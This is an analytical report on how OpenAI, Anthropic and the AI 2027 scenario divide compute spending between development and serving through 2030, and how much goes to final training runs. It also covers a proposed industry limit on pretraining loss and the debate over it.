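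## Forecasts of the split through 2030

The best share for development depends on income growth and on what customers will pay, so forecasters have to guess both. In early 2026, OpenAI forecast that training would take about two thirds of its compute spending through 2030. In AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, development takes 83% of a leading developer's compute by the end of 2027. The investment research firm 22V Research expects Anthropic to use a growing share of its compute to serve customers.

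### Two ways to build a forecast

One method starts with money:

total compute = revenue + outside funding − other costs

The gross margin gives the cost of serving, and development gets the rest.

Suppose a developer has $100 billion of revenue, $40 billion from investors and $30 billion of costs other than compute. It can spend $110 billion on compute. At a 60% margin, serving costs $40 billion and development gets the other $70 billion, or 64%. If the investors stop paying, serving still costs $40 billion, and development drops to $30 billion, or 43%. If the investors stay but the margin falls to 45%, serving costs $55 billion and development drops to $55 billion, or 50%. Development absorbs the whole shortfall in both cases, because the developer must serve its models to earn its revenue.

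The other method starts with chips. It multiplies the world's compute by one developer's share of it, then by the fraction that developer devotes to each use. Forecasters don't have to guess revenue this way, but the result can imply a profit margin that nobody would have assumed directly.

### OpenAI's rising target

In September 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected to spend more than $150 billion on computing from 2025 through 2030. Within a year, that forecast had risen more than fivefold.

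| Reported figure | Amount ($ billion) | Years | Costs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Over 150 | 2025–2030 | Computing |
| February 2026 | About 600 | To 2030 | Compute |
| Early 2026, internal forecast | 665 | To 2030 | Training and running models |
| July 2026 | 750 | To 2030 | Compute |
| July 2026 presentation | 856 | 2026–2030 | Computing power and infrastructure |

OpenAI gave investors the $600 billion figure a few months after Sam Altman spoke of $1.4 trillion in infrastructure commitments, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Compute Spend Could Hit $600 Billion by 2030*. Commitments can run past 2030, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI cancelled any. The Information obtained the $665 billion forecast at about the same time, and it may well be another version of the plan behind the $600 billion figure.

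The increase from $600 billion to $856 billion is 43%, but some of it may come from a change in definition. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) points out that OpenAI mentioned infrastructure only with the later figure. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) describes a 25% increase in projected compute spending. If the $750 billion figure uses the February definition, the remaining $106 billion could be infrastructure or a second increase.

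OpenAI's projected cash burn for 2026 to 2030 fell between May and July, from about $305 billion to $278 billion. Stan explains that partners finance much of the construction, so not all of the cost appears in OpenAI's cash flow. OpenAI also expected more revenue in 2030, with $350 billion in the July presentation, whereas the product forecasts from early 2026 add up to about $283 billion.

### The split in OpenAI's forecasts

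The early 2026 forecast separates training from running models. The Decoder puts training at nearly $440 billion of the $665 billion, or 66%, which leaves about $225 billion for running models. OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026 and around $65 billion in 2027. That leaves about $343 billion for 2028 through 2030, an average of about $114 billion a year, so training spending would grow at a much slower rate after 2027.

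The $225 billion estimate for running the models looks optimistic. OpenAI expected revenue of $30 billion in 2026 and $62 billion in 2027. If revenue then grew at a steady rate to $283 billion in 2030, it would total about $650 billion over the five years. Running the models would cost 35% of that, leaving an average margin of 65%, which is near the top of the 52% to 67% OpenAI expected and far above the 39% it achieved in the first quarter of 2026.

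The same forecast implies that training's share falls by 2030. OpenAI expected to take in $39 billion more cash than it spent in 2030, which limits its costs to about $244 billion. If running models takes 35% of revenue, or $99 billion, at most $145 billion is left for training, salaries and other costs. Training would then get at most 59% of compute spending, down from the 64% in the 2026 plan. If salaries and other costs came to $30 billion, training would get 54%.

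Reports on the July presentation give only total compute spending, so the table estimates how it might divide. In this estimate, compute spending starts at the $50 billion OpenAI planned for 2026 and grows 1.64-fold a year, for a five-year total of about $856 billion. Revenue grows steadily from $36 billion to $350 billion. All spending other than serving counts as development, including any infrastructure and the compute for free users that the margin leaves out, so development's shares are on the high side.

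| Gross margin | Development share, 2026 | 2028 | 2030 | All five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 75% | 71% | 66% | 69% |
| 50% | 64% | 58% | 52% | 56% |
| 39% | 56% | 49% | 42% | 46% |

On these assumptions, development stays above half of the spending through 2030 only if the margin improves substantially from its early 2026 level. On the steady growth path, OpenAI would also spend $365 billion on compute in 2030, more than its revenue. If the company still expects positive cash flow that year, it must do more of the spending earlier, and development's share in 2030 would be lower than the table shows.

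### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic hasn't said how it will divide the computing it has agreed to buy. An amended filing of 10 November 2026 raised the total slightly, to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. That leaves $381 billion due over the last 39 months of the period, or about $117 billion a year.

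How much of that goes to serving will depend heavily on the margin. Kahn reports that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or 15% of revenue and 27% of the compute expense. (His $9.7 billion figure for research computing exceeds Anthropic's entire compute expense, so it probably includes salaries and other costs.) At 15% of revenue, serving would take half of the $117 billion only once revenue reached $390 billion a year. At 50%, it would take half once revenue reached $117 billion a year, less than twice Anthropic's sales rate in the third quarter.

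Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its capacity around a scenario near the 10th percentile of growth, so that it can pay its bills if demand falls short. That implies demand should exceed the plan about nine times out of ten. When it does, Anthropic has to take compute from research, turn customers away or buy more at short notice. Its $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter suggests that it bought at least some of the extra compute it needed. A forecast based only on signed contracts would therefore probably understate both total compute spending and the part used to serve customers.

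### AI 2027 and the automation of research

Romeo Dean wrote the compute forecast for AI 2027 in April 2025. He uses the chip method, with OpenAI as the example of a leading developer. In his forecast, world compute grows 2.25-fold a year, and the developer's share of it rises from about 5% at the end of 2024 to as much as 20% at the end of 2027. He then divides the developer's chips among six uses, and calls this division "a best guess not an informed forecast".

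| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | First quarter of 2027 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

The first four rows are development. They rise from 65% in 2024 to 83% at the end of 2027.

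Dean based his 2024 shares on guesses about particular jobs. He assumed that OpenAI used an average of 250,000 H100s that year. He assigned 20% of them, or 50,000, to synthetic data, partly because he thinks GPT-4o had to generate about 16 tokens for every one good enough to keep. For training, he describes a pretraining run on 100,000 H100s for four months and reinforcement learning on the same number for two and a half months. Together these use only 22% of the year's chip time, so failed or unnamed runs would have to account for the rest of training's 40% share.

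In Dean's forecast, the shares change in 2027 because AI systems take over most of the research. In early 2027, the developer uses 6% of its compute to run about 300,000 copies of its model. These copies produce more ideas than the developer has chips to test, so it uses extra compute for experiments rather than more copies. It also stops large pretraining runs and keeps improving the model it trained in 2026, using large amounts of synthetic data. Alignment research gets only 3% of the compute used for data, experiments and AI researchers, or about 2% of the developer's total compute.

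Customers get a smaller share of compute partly because the developer delays releasing its best models, which are more valuable to it when used for research. The compute used to serve customers still grows, from about 75,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 2 million at the end of 2027.

### How AI 2027's assumptions have held up

The forecast for OpenAI's total compute has been close so far. The table compares it with OpenAI's 2025 results and 2026 plans. The forecast has two figures for each year's compute spending because its usage and finance sections are inconsistent.

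| OpenAI | Forecast for 2025 | Result | Forecast for 2026 | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average compute (million H100-equivalents) | 1.0 | About 0.9 | 4.0 | About 3.8, if the fleet quadruples |
| Compute spending ($ billion) | 12.5 or 16 | 16.3 | 30 or 40 | 50 planned |
| Revenue ($ billion) | 14 | 13.1 | 45 | 36 expected |
| Serving share | 30% | 35–50% | 28% | 36% implied by the plan |

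The averages in the second and fourth columns assume steady growth during the year, based on Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's fleet and its expectation of roughly fourfold growth in 2026. World compute has grown faster than Dean forecast. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, compared with the forecast of 18 million.

The forecast has been less accurate about how compute is divided among uses. Serving took a larger share of OpenAI's spending in 2025 than predicted, and probably will again in 2026. The comparison is inexact, because the forecast gives shares of chips rather than spending.

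The 4% for experiments in 2024 also looks too low. In Epoch AI's breakdown, OpenAI's research compute cost between $1 billion and $2 billion that year, or 17% to 29% of the total, depending on how the company wrote off the cost. The forecast may count some of this research as synthetic data, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. If experiments already took a fifth of compute in 2024, reaching 35% in 2027 would require a much smaller shift than the forecast describes.

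Some evidence supports the forecast's central idea that AI will do much of the research. Anthropic warned in a November amendment that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, Rijo reports. OpenAI's researchers are also using far more inference than a year ago, though in August 2026 this use was probably still below the forecast's 4% of compute. Neither fact shows that experiments have begun to take compute away from customers.

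### Forecasts in which serving grows

In *Anthropic: Leadership and Scale*, a note for 22V Research, Peterson (2026) expects training costs to flatten and become a smaller part of Anthropic's costs as demand grows. The share of compute that Anthropic sells should then rise. He calculates $45 billion of revenue from 2 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, assuming 60% of it is in use, half is sold to customers, and the price is $1.75 per million tokens. With 7 gigawatts, a price of $1.00 per million tokens and "similar assumptions" for the rest, he calculates more than $200 billion a year.

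The second figure requires each gigawatt to produce about 2.2 times as many tokens as in the first, which newer chips might well deliver, but it doesn't require the share of compute used for serving to grow. If Anthropic sold 70% of its compute instead of half, the same calculation would give $280 billion.

Peterson wrote before Anthropic filed its prospectus, and his starting point was probably wrong. If the $2.4 billion figure is right, serving took closer to a quarter of Anthropic's compute spending than half in the first part of 2026. Revenue will also exceed $45 billion even if the last quarter only matches the third. Anthropic has therefore been earning far more from each unit of serving compute than he assumed. Serving's share has plenty of room to rise, but Anthropic can also pay for a lot of research without using half of its chips to serve customers.

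Peterson also expects Anthropic to have more than 30 gigawatts by the end of the decade. He puts recent contracts at about $16 million a year per megawatt, and at that price 30 gigawatts would cost $480 billion a year. That is more than all of Anthropic's commitments before 2031 combined, so the forecast depends on contracts that Anthropic hasn't signed, or on much cheaper capacity. He thinks Anthropic can lower the cost by renting powered buildings and supplying its own chips.

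### Where the two kinds of forecast part

Forecasts differ most on margins. In AI 2027, the leading developer spends $120 billion on compute over the four quarters of 2027, including about $20 billion on serving, and has $140 billion of revenue. Its margin after serving costs is 86%. The table uses the forecast's spending and revenue and changes only the margin.

| Gross margin in 2027 | Serving compute ($ billion) | Serving share of compute |
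|---|---|---|
| 86%, as the forecast implies | 20 | 17% |
| 67%, the top of OpenAI's range | 46 | 39% |
| 50% | 70 | 58% |

A similar assumption explains much of the error for 2025. The forecast implied a margin of about 73% that year, while OpenAI's was 33% or 43%, depending on the source. But a margin of 86% is now plausible, because Anthropic seems to have reached about 85% in the first half of 2026. Anthropic may not sustain that margin as competitors cut prices, and Kahn notes that its prospectus lists lower token prices as a risk.

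The forecasts also disagree about whether a developer will sell its best model or keep it for its own researchers, as in AI 2027. If the developer sells the model, better research brings in more customers, and serving them takes chips. If it keeps the model, the improvements go toward further research. A developer with rivals may find it hard to withhold the model for long, because those rivals could earn the revenue it gives up and spend it on chips.

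Peterson assumes that training needs will level off at some point. Dean assumes that experiments become more valuable as AI researchers improve. Nobody has yet run a laboratory in which AI does most of the research, so the results for 2025 and 2026 can't show which assumption is right. Dean's view would gain support if a developer turned away paying customers while continuing to expand its research compute.

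### The limit set by world compute

All of these forecasts assume that the developers can get the chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's grew about threefold in 2025. As long as that difference lasts, a developer's share of the world's compute grows by a third each year:

share after t years = share today × (4/3)^t

Epoch AI illustrates this with OpenAI and Anthropic, assuming a combined share of 20%. That share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. The five largest developers together already had between 38% and 47% at the end of 2025. If all five grew fourfold a year, they would need every AI chip in the world sometime between mid-2028 and spring 2029. They would hit the limit sooner, because other buyers won't give up all of their chips.

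From then on, the leading developers can expand their compute only as fast as the world's supply grows. To keep expanding fourfold a year, they would need the world to add four times as much compute each year as it did the year before. Chips give about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so spending would have to rise about threefold annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $3.1 trillion in 2028 and $9.5 trillion in 2029, when it would equal roughly 8% of the present world economy. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the economy dramatically.

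Factory capacity may also be a limit. Dean expects growth in the number of AI chips to slow after 2027, from about 1.65-fold a year to 1.25-fold, as these chips use up the capacity of the most advanced production lines.

Progress would continue after developers reached the limit, because the stock of chips would keep growing even if spending stayed flat, and developers could still train new models with the compute they had. OpenAI already plans for slower growth. If spending rises 1.64-fold and chips improve by 30% a year, the compute it buys grows about 2.1-fold a year, well short of fourfold.

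Slower growth in total compute could change the split quickly. Suppose a developer has 100 chips, with 60 for development and 40 for serving, and customer demand triples in a year. If the fleet quadruples to 400, serving takes 120 and development gets 280, or 70%. If the fleet only doubles to 200, serving still takes 120 and development gets 80, or 40%. The developer could protect its research by raising prices or limiting use, as the developer in AI 2027 in effect does. Otherwise, a shortage of chips would shift the split towards serving even if research remained just as valuable.

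## How much future spending will go to larger training runs

A developer that spends $50 billion a year on compute, as OpenAI planned to in 2026, probably puts $2.5 billion to $5 billion of it into final training runs. That amount should rise as budgets grow, though perhaps more slowly. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 while its development spending was rising, and the evidence from late 2026 suggests that pretraining has improved by more than larger runs alone would produce.

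### From a budget to a run

The estimate multiplies three factors:

final runs = total compute × development share × final runs' share of development

If half of $50 billion goes to development and 10% to 20% of that half goes to final training runs, those runs cost $2.5 billion to $5 billion in total. The 10% to 20% range roughly covers the three developers that Denain and Wu studied. The table changes one factor at a time.

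| Total compute | Development share | Final runs' share of development | All final runs ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 50% | 10–20% | 2.5–5.0 |
| $40 billion | 50% | 10–20% | 2.0–4.0 |
| $50 billion | 40% | 10–20% | 2.0–4.0 |
| $50 billion | 64% | 10–20% | 3.2–6.4 |
| $50 billion | 50% | 6% | 1.5 |
| $50 billion | 50% | 23% | 5.8 |

The final runs' share matters most because it is the least certain. Its highest plausible value is almost four times its lowest, while the highest development share in the table is only 1.6 times the lowest. Final runs would cost about $1 billion if every factor were at its lowest value in the table, and about $7 billion if every factor were at its highest.

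This total for all final runs is an upper limit on the cost of the largest one, which depends on how many models the developer trains. In the 2024 estimate, GPT-4.5 accounted for roughly 80% of the $480 million OpenAI spent on final runs. If the largest run again took that share, it would cost $2 billion to $4 billion, whereas five equal runs would cost $0.5 billion to $1 billion each.

A training run can cost more than this limit in two cases. If a developer trains a bigger model but never releases it, the cost is counted under experiments. If a run continues into January, its cost is split between two years, so the total can exceed either year's figure.

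### Why runs may keep growing

When a budget grows quickly, even a small, constant share pays for much larger runs. OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026. At 9.6% of that budget, final runs would cost $3.1 billion, more than six times the 2024 figure. If the share halved, they would still cost $1.5 billion. The share would have to fall to 1.5% for spending on final runs to stay at its 2024 level.

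Chips also do about 30% more computing per dollar each year. If rental prices fell accordingly, a constant share of OpenAI's spending would buy 3.3 times as many operations each year as the year before. Rental prices rose in 2026, so a constant share probably bought less than that. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown four to five times a year, though it has little data on closed models since early 2025.

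Large runs also need enough connected chips. At $2 an hour per H100, $2.5 billion pays for 1.25 billion chip-hours. A developer would need roughly 430,000 H100s to use those hours in four months, about as long as GPT-4.5's pretraining probably took. That is seven times the middle estimate for GPT-4.5's cluster and a quarter of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

New data centres should ease this constraint. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, and each megawatt supports as many H100-equivalents as it did in 2025, the same run would occupy about 4% of the fleet. The chips would still have to be close enough together to work on one model.

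### Why budgets may grow faster than runs

A developer has reason to enlarge a training run only if the extra money does more good there than elsewhere. Suppose $300 million of experiments makes a $1 billion run twice as efficient. The developer gets the model that a $2 billion run would have produced, saves $700 million, and can reuse the improvement in later runs.

Reinforcement learning has offered even better returns. Post-training used so little compute that tripling it cost little, and with the reasoning techniques of late 2024, this helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimates from limited data that these techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training matches one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million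 of the old post-training.

The gains may depend on the task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on several measures around the time reasoning models appeared, but not on a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. This may be because developers hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at those conditions.

Expanding post-training adds little to the cost of a training run only while post-training is a small part of the run, which may not be for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that reasoning post-training could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of the size of pretraining to the same size in eight months.

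Larger models also cost more to serve. This may have encouraged OpenAI to keep GPT-5 small, although Epoch AI points out that OpenAI could instead have trained a large model and transferred its abilities to a cheaper one.

For some time, the largest training runs have not produced the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch AI. The compute of the largest runs was growing fivefold a year, which comes to 56-fold over the same period, but some of the resulting models, such as Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly beat rivals trained with less compute.

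### GPT-5 as a test

Training runs do not always grow with budgets. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though Epoch AI put OpenAI's development spending at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 would have used far more than GPT-4.5 if OpenAI had kept to its old pattern of raising training compute about 100-fold with each whole-number generation.

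Epoch AI gives two reasons why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Post-training improved models more per dollar than pretraining did, and OpenAI couldn't yet do enough post-training to use GPT-4.5's level of compute productively. Doing so would have required more good training data than OpenAI had and many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. OpenAI was also short of time, because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. It therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released GPT-5 in August 2025.

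The episode shows that a budget can grow while the main run shrinks. Runs may not stay small, though, because Epoch AI considers the causes temporary. In September 2025, it predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It expected that by then OpenAI would have many more chips, and post-training would be such a large part of the run that expanding it further would take much more compute. It added that shortages of text for pretraining or tasks for reinforcement learning could prove the prediction wrong. The answer could also depend on what counts as part of a training run. If a large model generates the data for a smaller one, an analyst could count the large model's training or leave it out.

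Anthropic's 2026 models support the case for slower growth. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. On H100s at 30% utilisation and $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $190 million. By the same conversion, the middle estimate for GPT-4.5 is 2 × 10²⁶ operations, so most of these Claude models probably used less than half as much compute as GPT-4.5.

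They may have cost more than $190 million, because reinforcement learning keeps chips less busy. If half of the 10²⁶ operations were reinforcement learning at 5% utilisation, the run would cost about $650 million. That is still small compared with Anthropic's compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. But "most" doesn't rule out one or two much larger runs, and the disclosure doesn't cover models that Anthropic keeps for internal use.

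### What the pretraining-loss record shows

The evidence on GPT-6 is less direct. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A loss of 0.90 corresponds to a typical probability of 41%, and a loss of 0.69 to 50%.

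OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, it falls by about 0.12 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

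Larger runs, better methods and better data all lower the loss. The chart's horizontal axis shows dates instead of training compute, so the chart doesn't show how much each contributed. Raschka says he would like to see the same plot with compute on that axis.

A comparison of two older models suggests that size alone can't explain the fall in loss. OpenAI probably used similar methods for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, since it released the first in the same month that it probably began pretraining the second. On middle estimates, GPT-4.5 used about nine times as many operations, but its loss was only 0.027 lower (about 0.876, compared with 0.903 for GPT-4o). At that rate, a fall of 0.12 would take a run thousands of times larger, which no developer could afford.

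That result depends heavily on the inputs. With the highest estimate for GPT-4o's compute and the lowest for GPT-4.5's, a run about 15 times larger would be enough, and OpenAI could pay for one. GPT-4.5 may also have been an unusually inefficient run, in which case extra compute can achieve more than its results suggest.

OpenAI may partly have been catching up. gw (2026) points out in a forum comment on *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research arriving at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the methods it had saved up, and then used spare chips for a few progressively larger runs.

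The order of the models on the chart fits that account. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, and that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5. The large gains came later, with GPT-6.2 and an internal model.

Some of the acceleration could come from the measurement. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz warns that the chart may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could hide earlier progress and make the later fall look steeper. The sample of code is also small, and adding more code to the training data could lower the loss on that sample without improving the model as much at other things.

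In separate experiments for *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each combination of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, one ten-millionth of a 10²⁶-operation frontier run, so the relative gains from data and design could be quite different at the frontier.

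The effects of larger runs and better methods are also hard to separate in principle. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a new design saves about 10% of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. If a developer adopts such a design and enlarges its run at the same time, part of the gain comes from the two changes together. Such improvements also give developers a reason to spend more on large runs.

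The record therefore most likely reflects both, with better methods accounting for much of it. Epoch AI's prediction about GPT-6 remains plausible but unconfirmed. A run larger than GPT-4.5's would help explain GPT-6.2's low loss, but better methods could have produced that loss without a larger run.

### If developers limit pretraining loss

Pachocki published the record to support a proposal that could change how developers spend compute. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggests that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they have reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

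Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He mainly objects that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Faisal gives the figures he used, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores from Anthropic's version of a general capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
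|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also argues that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). His third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach models to behave in ways people don't intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

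A limit on pretraining perplexity would change what a final run contains, but it might not make the run cheaper. Suppose a developer spends $500 million on pretraining and $500 million on reinforcement learning. If the limit removes the reason to expand pretraining and the developer triples its spending on reinforcement learning instead, the run's cost doubles to $2 billion. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) says it is plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, developers would have a strong reason to put money into post-training.

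Research on pretraining could also continue under the limit. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes Anthropic's concern that developers would use the time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues warn that these methods would accumulate unused and allow rapid progress once the limit was relaxed or a company broke it. Spending on experiments would rise relative to spending on final runs while the limit held, and large pretraining runs could return quickly afterwards.
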